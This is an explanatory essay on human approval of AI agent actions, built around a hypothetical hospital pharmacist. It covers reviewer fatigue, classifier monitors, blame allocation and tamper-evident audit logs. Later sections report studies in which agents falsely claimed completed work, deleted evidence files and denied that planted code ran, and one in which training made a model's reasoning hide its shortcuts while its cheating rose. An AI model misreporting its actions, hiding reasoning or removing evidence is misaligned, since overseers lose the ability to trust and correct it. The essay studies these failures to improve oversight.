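If he catches 13.6% of the harmful actions that reach him, as Anthropic's testers did, he prevents 1.2 harms a day and 8.8 still occur. If he catches 80% with the same software, he prevents 7.2 and 2.8 still occur, including the one the trigger missed.

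The pharmacist also gets little feedback to keep him alert. Only 9 of the 209 halts concern a harmful action, so he would be right about 96% of the time if he approved everything. A perfect reviewer would also approve about 96% of the requests. For the same reason, the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code does not by itself show that users are careless.

The volume in this example is plausible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Under the older system, 720 of them would have waited for a person, which at a minute each would take 12 hours. OpenAI instead had a second AI agent review them, and it refused 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

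### Asking less often

The hospital could choose a less sensitive trigger. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. In its comparison, a reviewer who gets five requests a day reads each one, while a reviewer who gets five hundred approves a malicious action among them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft would similarly refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

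Suppose the new trigger stops only 7 of the 10 harmful actions, but also only 0.2% of the harmless ones, or about 20. The benefit depends on how much more carefully the pharmacist reads.

| Trigger | Halts a day | Time at a minute each | Share of stopped harms he catches | Harms prevented a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209 | 3.5 hours | 13.6% | 1.2 |
| Original | 209 | 3.5 hours | 80% | 7.2 |
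| Less sensitive | 27 | 27 minutes | 17% | 1.2 |
| Less sensitive | 27 | 27 minutes | 80% | 5.6 |

If fewer requests raise his catch rate from 13.6% to 80%, the hospital prevents more than four times as many harms, even though its trigger misses more of them. If the rate rises only to 17%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, the hospital saves three hours of his time but prevents no more harm than before.

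Yan's experiment gives little reason to expect a large improvement from making fewer requests. People who received 10 requests blocked slightly fewer of the actions that went too far than people who received 18. But participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average, which may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

How often people expect to find something wrong may matter as much as the number of requests. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three. Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous command among ordinary ones, and more than five in six missed it. The two groups differed in many ways, but players who know that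 threats are common have good reason to look for them. The pharmacist is closer to the testers, because only about one in every 23 halts involves a harmful action. The hospital could test him by occasionally sending a fake harmful cancellation, which might also keep him more alert.

### Asking better questions

An approval request usually describes only the next step, which can look harmless even when the whole task has gone wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

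They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

- With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests.
- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43%.
- With the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps added, they approved 33%.
- With the same facts arranged around a plain statement of the consequence, they approved 24%.

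Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The benefit of also stating the consequence is less certain, because the estimate is compatible with a range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The median decision took 33 seconds with the statement of the consequence, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. At that pace, 209 halts would take about 1.9 hours instead of just under one. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests.

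At the hospital, such a request might read: "This order supplies a patient whose next dose is due tomorrow. If you cancel it, no other order will arrive in time." The pharmacist would be unlikely to confuse that with a request about duplicate glove orders. But Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident statement could also produce automation bias if it is wrong, so they link each statement to the records behind it and show where evidence is missing. Their participants also saw a forbidden request half the time, so a pharmacist who rarely sees one may do worse.

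Reviewing a whole plan may engage people more than reviewing single steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that they catch more harm.

Zhong and colleagues would move much of the review to the end. Their file system keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user has seen their combined effect and accepted them. The agent can also inspect and undo its own work. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents corrected the problem themselves in 8, and in the other 3 the changes stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. The hospital could similarly collect the day's proposed cancellations and give the pharmacist one list in the evening. He might also notice patterns that are hard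 to see when requests arrive one at a time.

Late review works only for actions that can wait and that somebody can still undo. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that, and Zhong and colleagues still want a halt before it reads one. Late review can also let an early mistake affect everything that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way to confirming only at the end.

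### When the classifier is the better reviewer

Hossain and colleagues also tested letting their monitoring software block actions without a person involved. One agent then carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 when nothing stopped it. Anthropic's result is similar. For computer commands, at least, there is fairly good evidence that software can be a much better reviewer than a person who approves requests all day.

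If this were also true of drug orders, and a classifier caught 89% of the 9 harmful actions that the trigger stops each day, it would prevent 8 harms a day and take none of the pharmacist's time. A pharmacist who did no better than Anthropic's testers would prevent 1.2. The hospital could keep him as a second check, but the testers added only 6 catches to the classifier's 937. If he had good information and caught 80%, he would prevent 7.2, and the choice between him and the classifier would be much closer.

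But the hospital introduced the halt both to prevent harm and so that somebody could answer for the decision. The classifier cannot do that, and the manager can answer only for choosing the classifier and for the rules it applies, because she does not decide on individual orders.

Hossain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software decides the clear cases and people decide the uncertain ones. Claude Code already does something like this, returning to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This keeps people involved when the software blocks actions or is unsure about them. But the software can also wrongly allow a harmful action without asking anyone, because it missed the danger or misjudged what the user had agreed to.

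The hospital therefore has to choose whether to keep the pharmacist's approval. If it does, a person decides, but more patients may come to harm, and the pharmacist will be the obvious person to blame, fairly or not. Fewer patients come to harm if the hospital relies on the classifier instead, but no person will have decided to cancel the orders of those who do.

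## Is the person who approves blamed fairly?

Suppose the pharmacist approves the cancellation and the patient misses a dose. When the hospital investigates, it will quickly find the pharmacist's signed and timed approval. The manager decided months earlier what would trigger a halt, and an engineer at the provider decided what the screen would show, but their decisions are harder to connect to this patient. The investigators may conclude that the pharmacist made the mistake. They may be right, or they may be blaming him for a system he had little power over.

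### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, so that the technology seems faultless. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, and a valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators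 had to judge the amount of water from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described deeper problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation. Engineers had designed a control room that misled the operators, and managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks but chosen not to shut the reactor down.

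Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the public learned of it only after months of inquiries. A pharmacist may be most at risk of blame when an accident becomes news at once, before anyone has examined the software.

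### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel and was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

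| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised an emergency but held back the brakes for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| 0.2 seconds | The software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
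| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez turned the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of how Herzberg had been moving, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. The car covered about 60 feet in that second. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and the designers had not let the car brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

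The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

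Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she had spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and the phone's records showed it was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If Uber expected drivers to follow such messages on the road, that account would put more of the blame on the company. On either account she was not watching the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

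The NTSB also found that Uber had made inattention more likely. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to watch it less closely over time, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and it rarely used its in-car cameras to check what drivers were doing.

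The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, but a reader could easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of fault. But Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

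Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company criminally. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had left her alone in the car, an accident was only a matter of time.

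Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had three weeks of training and could have braked or steered at any moment, so it is hard to argue that she deserved no blame. The stronger complaint is that she bore the criminal blame alone. Other people's decisions to remove the second employee and to hold back the brakes without sounding an alert also contributed to Herzberg's death. The pharmacist has one advantage over Vasquez, whose car kept moving, because a halted agent waits for his answer.

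### Whom do people blame?

Experiments suggest that the public reaction to a case like this may be fairly typical. Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other was on standby, and each could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies.

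A human's presence also reduced blame for the machine's side, meaning the car or the company that designed it. In the first study, with 786 participants, that side scored 68 for blame when both drivers were machines and 57.2 when the standby driver was human, although the machine had made the same mistake. In the second study, with 382 participants, a fully automated car scored 75.6 and a car with a human on standby scored 59.5. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 participants, humans received only 2.6 points more blame than machines.

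Office work produces a similar pattern. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not show which member had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people gave a human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did this even when they had to imagine being that human. This seems to be mainly because people regard an AI as less free to choose what it does. But the studies did not measure blame for the bank or the AI's supplier, so the extra blame may have shifted to the human from the AI rather than from either company.

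How an accident is described may also affect who is blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story lowered people's ratings of the human user but barely changed their judgement of the AI. If this holds more widely, an accident report that describes what the manager and the provider's engineers decided would protect the pharmacist better than one that criticises only the software.

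For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. Each person divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that offered the AI and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

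One participant gave 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI could no longer be blamed, the same person gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell even though the AI was its product. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. In 27%, the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share.

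None of these experiments tested someone in the pharmacist's position, who approves a single action that a halted agent has proposed. Awad and Levine's standby driver comes closest. Together, the experiments give moderate support to the worry that a human approver draws blame away from a company, and good reason to doubt that blame for a machine automatically passes to the company behind it.

### Review as an empty ritual

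An organisation can gain from a reviewer even when nothing goes wrong. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people how fair they found the way a case was decided, whether it concerned a sentence, bail or arbitration. Sometimes a judge or arbitrator decided alone, sometimes an algorithm did, and sometimes a person decided after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm alone less fair than a human judge. Adding a human with the final say removed this difference, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The difference disappeared completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

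Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Patients might trust the hospital's agent more because a pharmacist approves its cancellations, without asking how long he spends on each. But human involvement does not always reassure people. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which being able to contest decisions made them seem fairer, but which found no evidence that human oversight did.

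Reviewers seem to notice when they have nothing to decide. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but some participants could choose from only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two or more, and having two, four or six made no significant difference.

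The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the software never removed the right action in the first nine emergencies. The safest design therefore left the human with the least responsibility. These participants did not hold the drone's developer any more responsible, so some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared, at least as they saw it.

All participants in the experiment could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Rejecting everything would not have saved the drone, and Faas and colleagues describe it as probably a "pseudo-choice". The pharmacist's "refuse" button could be one too. If the agent repeats the request a minute later, or the manager overrules every refusal, refusing does not change the outcome. Baum and colleagues distinguish an oversight role that somebody actually carries out from one that exists only on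 paper, but a signed approval looks the same in both cases.

### Why name an approver at all?

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to make a particular person sign. When many people share a decision, each can assume that somebody else has checked it. A person who expects to answer for the result has more reason to look carefully, and a patient knows whom to ask. Surgeons already answer for the operations they perform, and engineers for the designs they sign. A US aviation rule, which Elish quotes, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation.

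The aviation rule gives pilots authority along with responsibility. A surgeon can likewise refuse to operate, and an engineer can withhold a signature until someone has redone the calculations. A pharmacist who answers 209 requests in a shift and cannot change what appears on his screen has much less control, though his signature looks similar. Elish doubts that even pilots still have authority to match their responsibility. In an Airbus flying normally, she writes, the computer's decisions take priority over the pilot's, yet the pilot is still legally responsible. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can be worth having and still be unfair to its operators.

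Vasquez's case also suggests that expecting to be held responsible for an accident is not enough to keep a person alert. She knew that her job was to prevent a crash, but crashes were rare and Uber seldom checked on her before one happened. Afterwards, the company put a second employee back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention while they worked. A hospital could similarly review a sample of the pharmacist's approvals every week and discuss them with him. He would then have a reason to take care on ordinary days, and the manager would find out early if the job was impossible.

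### When is it fair to blame the approver?

The control and knowledge conditions imply five requirements. The first three concern what the pharmacist could have known, and the last two concern what he could have done about it.

- **Information.** The request has to contain the facts that would reveal a mistake. At Three Mile Island, the operators reasoned sensibly from a misleading reading. The pharmacist needs to see the patient behind each order.
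- **Time.** At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' participants, 209 requests take almost two hours. If the hospital allows him half an hour, he has less than nine seconds for each.
- **Competence.** He knows about drugs, but he also has to know how the agent goes wrong. If the provider or the manager knew that it mistakes standing orders for duplicates, they should have told him.
- **Power to refuse.** His refusal has to keep the order open until somebody with the authority to overrule him has examined the same evidence. That person then answers for the decision to overrule him.
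- **No penalty for stopping.** Most of the requests he refuses out of caution will turn out to have been harmless. If the hospital counts these refusals against him, or rewards him for clearing the queue, it is paying him to approve.

The pharmacist may be excused if any one of these requirements was not met. He might have had plenty of time but a screen that left out information about the patient, or all the information but no power to refuse. The manager should have to show that the requirements were met, because she controls the screen, the staffing and the targets. The pharmacist can hardly use his own signature to prove that he had only nine seconds to read a request.

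One useful check is whether other competent pharmacists would have caught the mistake under the same conditions. Most of Anthropic's testers would have failed this check, which suggests that a single wrong approval is weak evidence of unusual carelessness. The check has limits, since a whole profession can be careless. But if almost everyone fails at a task, redesigning the task will probably help the next patient more than punishing one person.

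If the screen asked only whether to cancel a duplicate, the hospital did not meet the first requirement, and most of the blame belongs to the people who designed that request and approved its design. The pharmacist may still deserve some blame if he knew for weeks that he was approving requests he could not judge and told nobody, provided he could have spoken up without risking his job. If he warned the manager and she changed nothing, some of the blame shifts from him to her. But if the hospital met all five requirements and he approved the request without reading it, he is at fault.

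## What can an audit trail establish?

Whether the pharmacist was at fault depends on details such as what his screen showed, how long he looked at it and whether he had already refused the same request. Nobody will remember these accurately a month later, but an audit trail can preserve them. Nian and colleagues want to use the trail to answer questions about events, compliance and responsibility, but these need separate answers.

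The hospital's log might show that the agent cancelled the order at 2:14 a.m., after the pharmacist approved. Whether this broke a rule depends on the hospital's rules at the time. If it broke none, the patient can still ask who should be held responsible for the rules.

Nian and colleagues also define responsibility narrowly, as a chain of people and programs that runs from an action back to whoever set it in motion. Investigators can use the chain to identify whose conduct to examine, but they still have to judge whether anyone in it deserves blame.

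### From flight recorders to agents

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, called an "ethical black box". *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for one. The device records the robot's sensor data, motor commands and control software decisions so that people can investigate accidents and near misses.

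Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed such an investigation in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers acted out an accident involving a powered frame that one of them wore. Other volunteers then interviewed the victim and the witnesses, and compared their testimony with the recorded data. The investigators had to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, but not who was to blame.

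A recorder designed for robots would have to be adapted for the hospital's agent. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) expects the robot's recorder to overwrite old data, as do the flight and car recorders it is modelled on. Flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds, but the hospital's agent acted on a lesson it had stored weeks earlier. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expects investigators to learn exactly why a robot made a wrong decision by reading the successive states of its ethical governor, the kind of control that Arkin designed. That is plausible for a program that applies written rules, but a language model has no comparable list of rules to read.

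### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues argue that a record has to meet five conditions before anyone can base a defensible verdict on it.

| Condition | What investigators need | How the hospital's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Enough detail to reconstruct each important action | It shows that the agent used the ordering system, but not which order it changed |
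| Lifecycle coverage | The steps around the action, including refusals, retries and approvals | It omits that the pharmacist refused the request twice before approving it |
| Policy checkability | Every fact that the hospital's rules depend on | It omits whether the order supplied a patient |
| Responsibility attribution | The whole chain behind the action | It names the agent, but not the person or other agent that gave it the task |
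| Evidence integrity | Protection against undetected changes | An administrator could edit it after the patient complains |

A log can contain every action and still be useless if each entry records only that the agent used a tool. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions are recorded and how much detail is kept about each. They also observe that ordinary logs show what each step did but not what it relied on. In the hospital case, an ordinary log would omit the most important fact, that the agent relied on a note about surgical gloves.

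The third condition leads to a small proposition. Checking a rule requires certain facts, which Nian and colleagues call fields. If any one of these fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the answer is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". This is true by definition, because investigators can decide the rule only if those entries together supply all its fields.

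The hospital requires a pharmacist to approve any cancellation of a patient's order. The log shows a cancellation and no approval, which breaks the rule only if the order was for a patient rather than for general stock. If the log doesn't record which kind of order it was, investigators can't tell from it whether anyone broke the rule, however many other entries it contains. They could look in the ordering system, but only if it still holds that information. The proposition is slightly too strict for practical use, since a recorded approval would show compliance for either kind of order. Still, the manager can use it before the agent starts work, by checking that the log will record every fact her rules mention.

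This works only for rules that a machine can check. It takes judgement to decide whether the agent's request gave the pharmacist a fair picture of the two orders, and Nian and colleagues leave rules that require such judgement for later research.

### How to make tampering visible

People who might be at fault often control the log, so its protection matters as much as its contents. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels:

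- **Level 0:** Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- **Level 1:** The log accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. Nothing mathematical ties the entries together.
- **Level 2:** A hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** The software also signs entries, singly or in batches, so that an outsider can verify them without trusting the system that produced them.

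A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Changing a single letter of the text changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

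An administrator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints, so the chain is much more useful if someone else already holds a recent fingerprint. Signatures have a similar weakness, because a hospital that holds the signing key can rewrite its log and sign the new version. In *AUDITA*, Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen address this by regularly combining the fingerprints of all recent messages into one and giving a copy to the provider, the operator, the insurer and the regulator. If one of them then rewrites the record, the others can detect it.

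The hospital also has to turn this protection on in time. If it signs the log after the patient complains, the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since then. Signing also doesn't restore events the software never recorded or correct false entries. Fernandez's Accountability Proof Block has the same limits for a single approval.

### How close are today's agents?

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that such records are rare but feasible. First, a program searched the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. They reason that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

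This evidence is indirect, because the program scanned for security flaws, not missing records. The count may also be too high. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it reported 680 problems, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the six projects may have a lower rate of false alarms.

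Stronger evidence comes from Aegis, a program that checks each tool request before it takes effect and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Over 1,000 requests, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is a poor reason not to keep a record. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless requests. But it recorded only which program carried out each action and in which session, not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

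For the third, the researchers asked what investigators can learn when the log is gone and only the agents' text survives. They slightly altered the models' choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key, so that someone with the key could later recognise each agent's writing. With four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its accuracy at naming agents was only 21% to 24%, though the alternatives reached 4% at best. The provider must build in the pattern beforehand, so a hospital that kept no log cannot add it after the event.

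All three tools come from the same group of researchers, who have not yet carried out a complete audit of one working system.

### Tracing harm through several agents

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent. On the night of the missed dose, the hospital's agent cancels the standing order as a duplicate, and the supplier's agent independently closes it because of a mistaken stock figure. Either action alone would have caused the missed dose, so the hospital and the supplier can each say that the patient would have missed it anyway.

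Du and Chen designed AUDITA for cases like this. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect it intends. After a harm, the analysis runs in four steps:

1. The software collects every verified message that led to the harm, along with every required message that nobody sent, such as a missing alert.
2. It discards messages whose effects never arrived. If the supplier's cancellation had failed because a server was down, it would drop out here.
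3. It looks for the smallest sets of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm. An action's grade is 1 divided by the size of the set, plus any other facts the test has to hold fixed. In this case both cancellations have to go, so each gets ½.
4. It reruns the events without those actions, to confirm that the harm would not have happened.

Two agents can each get a full grade of 1, so the grades are not shares of blame. This would happen if the patient had missed the dose only because both agents acted, since removing either action would have saved him. AUDITA then compares each participant's conduct with its registered duties and treats a participant as culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

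Du and Chen first tested AUDITA on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers and a verifier. They introduced faults and measured how far each method's grades of responsibility differed from the correct ones. AUDITA had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to name the agent at fault. The next best method, which comes from game theory and divides credit among players, had an error of 0.223, and it beat AUDITA when the team used the smallest of three models. In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that names a single agent would have missed one of them.

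The second test used simulated factory accidents with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents. AUDITA made no errors, including in the 300 accidents where nobody was at fault. The language models named a culprit in all 300, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". A hospital that asks a chatbot to read its logs and identify who was at fault should therefore expect it to name someone even when nobody was.

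The correct answers came from the same theory of causation that AUDITA applies, so the perfect score shows only that the program applies the theory accurately in a simulator, where it can rerun everything. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language models. Exact reruns also require fixed models and settings, which a hospital that rents its agent over the internet may not have.

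When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the list of duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore has much influence over who is found culpable. If the manager writes them, she can give the pharmacist a duty to check every cancellation and herself only a duty to provide a screen. Even a flawless audit will then find the pharmacist culpable.

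Du and Chen also prove that wherever someone can follow all the rules and still make an honest mistake, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who did their duty and identify everyone whose mistake caused the harm. This is close to the case that worried Matthias. AUDITA reports a participant who makes such a mistake as involved but not culpable, which describes a responsibility gap precisely but does not close it. When AUDITA does find a culprit, it may be a program. The hospital would then know that its agent had breached a duty, but would still have to find out which person, if any, should have prevented the breach.

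### Is a model's own account good evidence?

The investigators could also ask the agent why it cancelled the order, or read its end-of-shift report, but such accounts are often wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks of experiments in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' complaints about agents and found 679, or 10.3%, in which an agent had misreported its own actions. In one, an agent reported that it had updated all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Complaints over-represent failures, so 10.3% is not the rate at which agents misreport.

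*CURA* (2026) gives results for two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. When the stronger agent declared a task complete, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. The weaker agent reported failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did, although it failed 71 tasks. A hospital that upgrades its agent might therefore receive fewer failure reports for reasons that have little to do with safety.

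The most relevant experiment, *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), compared agents' reports with an independent log. Researchers set a trap in which a planted file could run in place of a trusted one. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the problem in only 13. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although the log showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file that would have revealed the problem. The researchers could establish what had happened only from the separate log.

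Errors can spread when one agent reports to another. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model sometimes passes on other agents' claims to users without verifying them. Not every false report does serious damage. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which most misunderstandings between agents and developers, including those about progress, led to wasted effort and lost trust. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

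Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which might seem closer to the truth than a report written afterwards. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), OpenAI found that a second model could detect cheating on programming tasks far better if it read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions.

The way a company trains a model can destroy that value, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning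 them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

This was one small run, and it did not produce a released model. It still shows that a model's reasoning can become less candid while its behaviour gets worse. Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

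The hospital should keep the agent's reasoning and reports as leads to check against the control software's own log. A signed report proves that the agent wrote it, but not that it is true. If the agent wrote "both orders cover general stock", investigators can establish what it told the pharmacist, which matters a great deal for judging him, but not why the agent made the mistake.

### Privacy and unread logs

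A log detailed enough to settle these questions is also sensitive. It would show which drugs each patient takes, from which a reader could often guess their illnesses. It would also time each of the pharmacist's decisions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data-protection rules, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible.

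Tamper protection makes the conflict worse, because deleting a patient's details from a hash chain looks like tampering. The hospital could store the details separately and keep only their fingerprint in the chain. It could then delete the details without breaking the chain, but investigators would lose that information. Nian and colleagues mention such methods and concede that nobody has yet shown which of them preserve enough evidence for an audit.

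An audit log is easier to store than to read. AUDITA's signed messages average 393 bytes, so 10,000 of them would take up about four megabytes. At ten seconds an entry, a person would need almost 28 hours to read one day's 10,000 actions. If the manager reads 100 entries chosen at random, and 10 of the day's actions are harmful, her sample will include a harmful one on only about one day in ten. She would do better to read every cancellation that affects a patient, if the log identifies them. Software could check every entry, but it may miss the same things the trigger missed.

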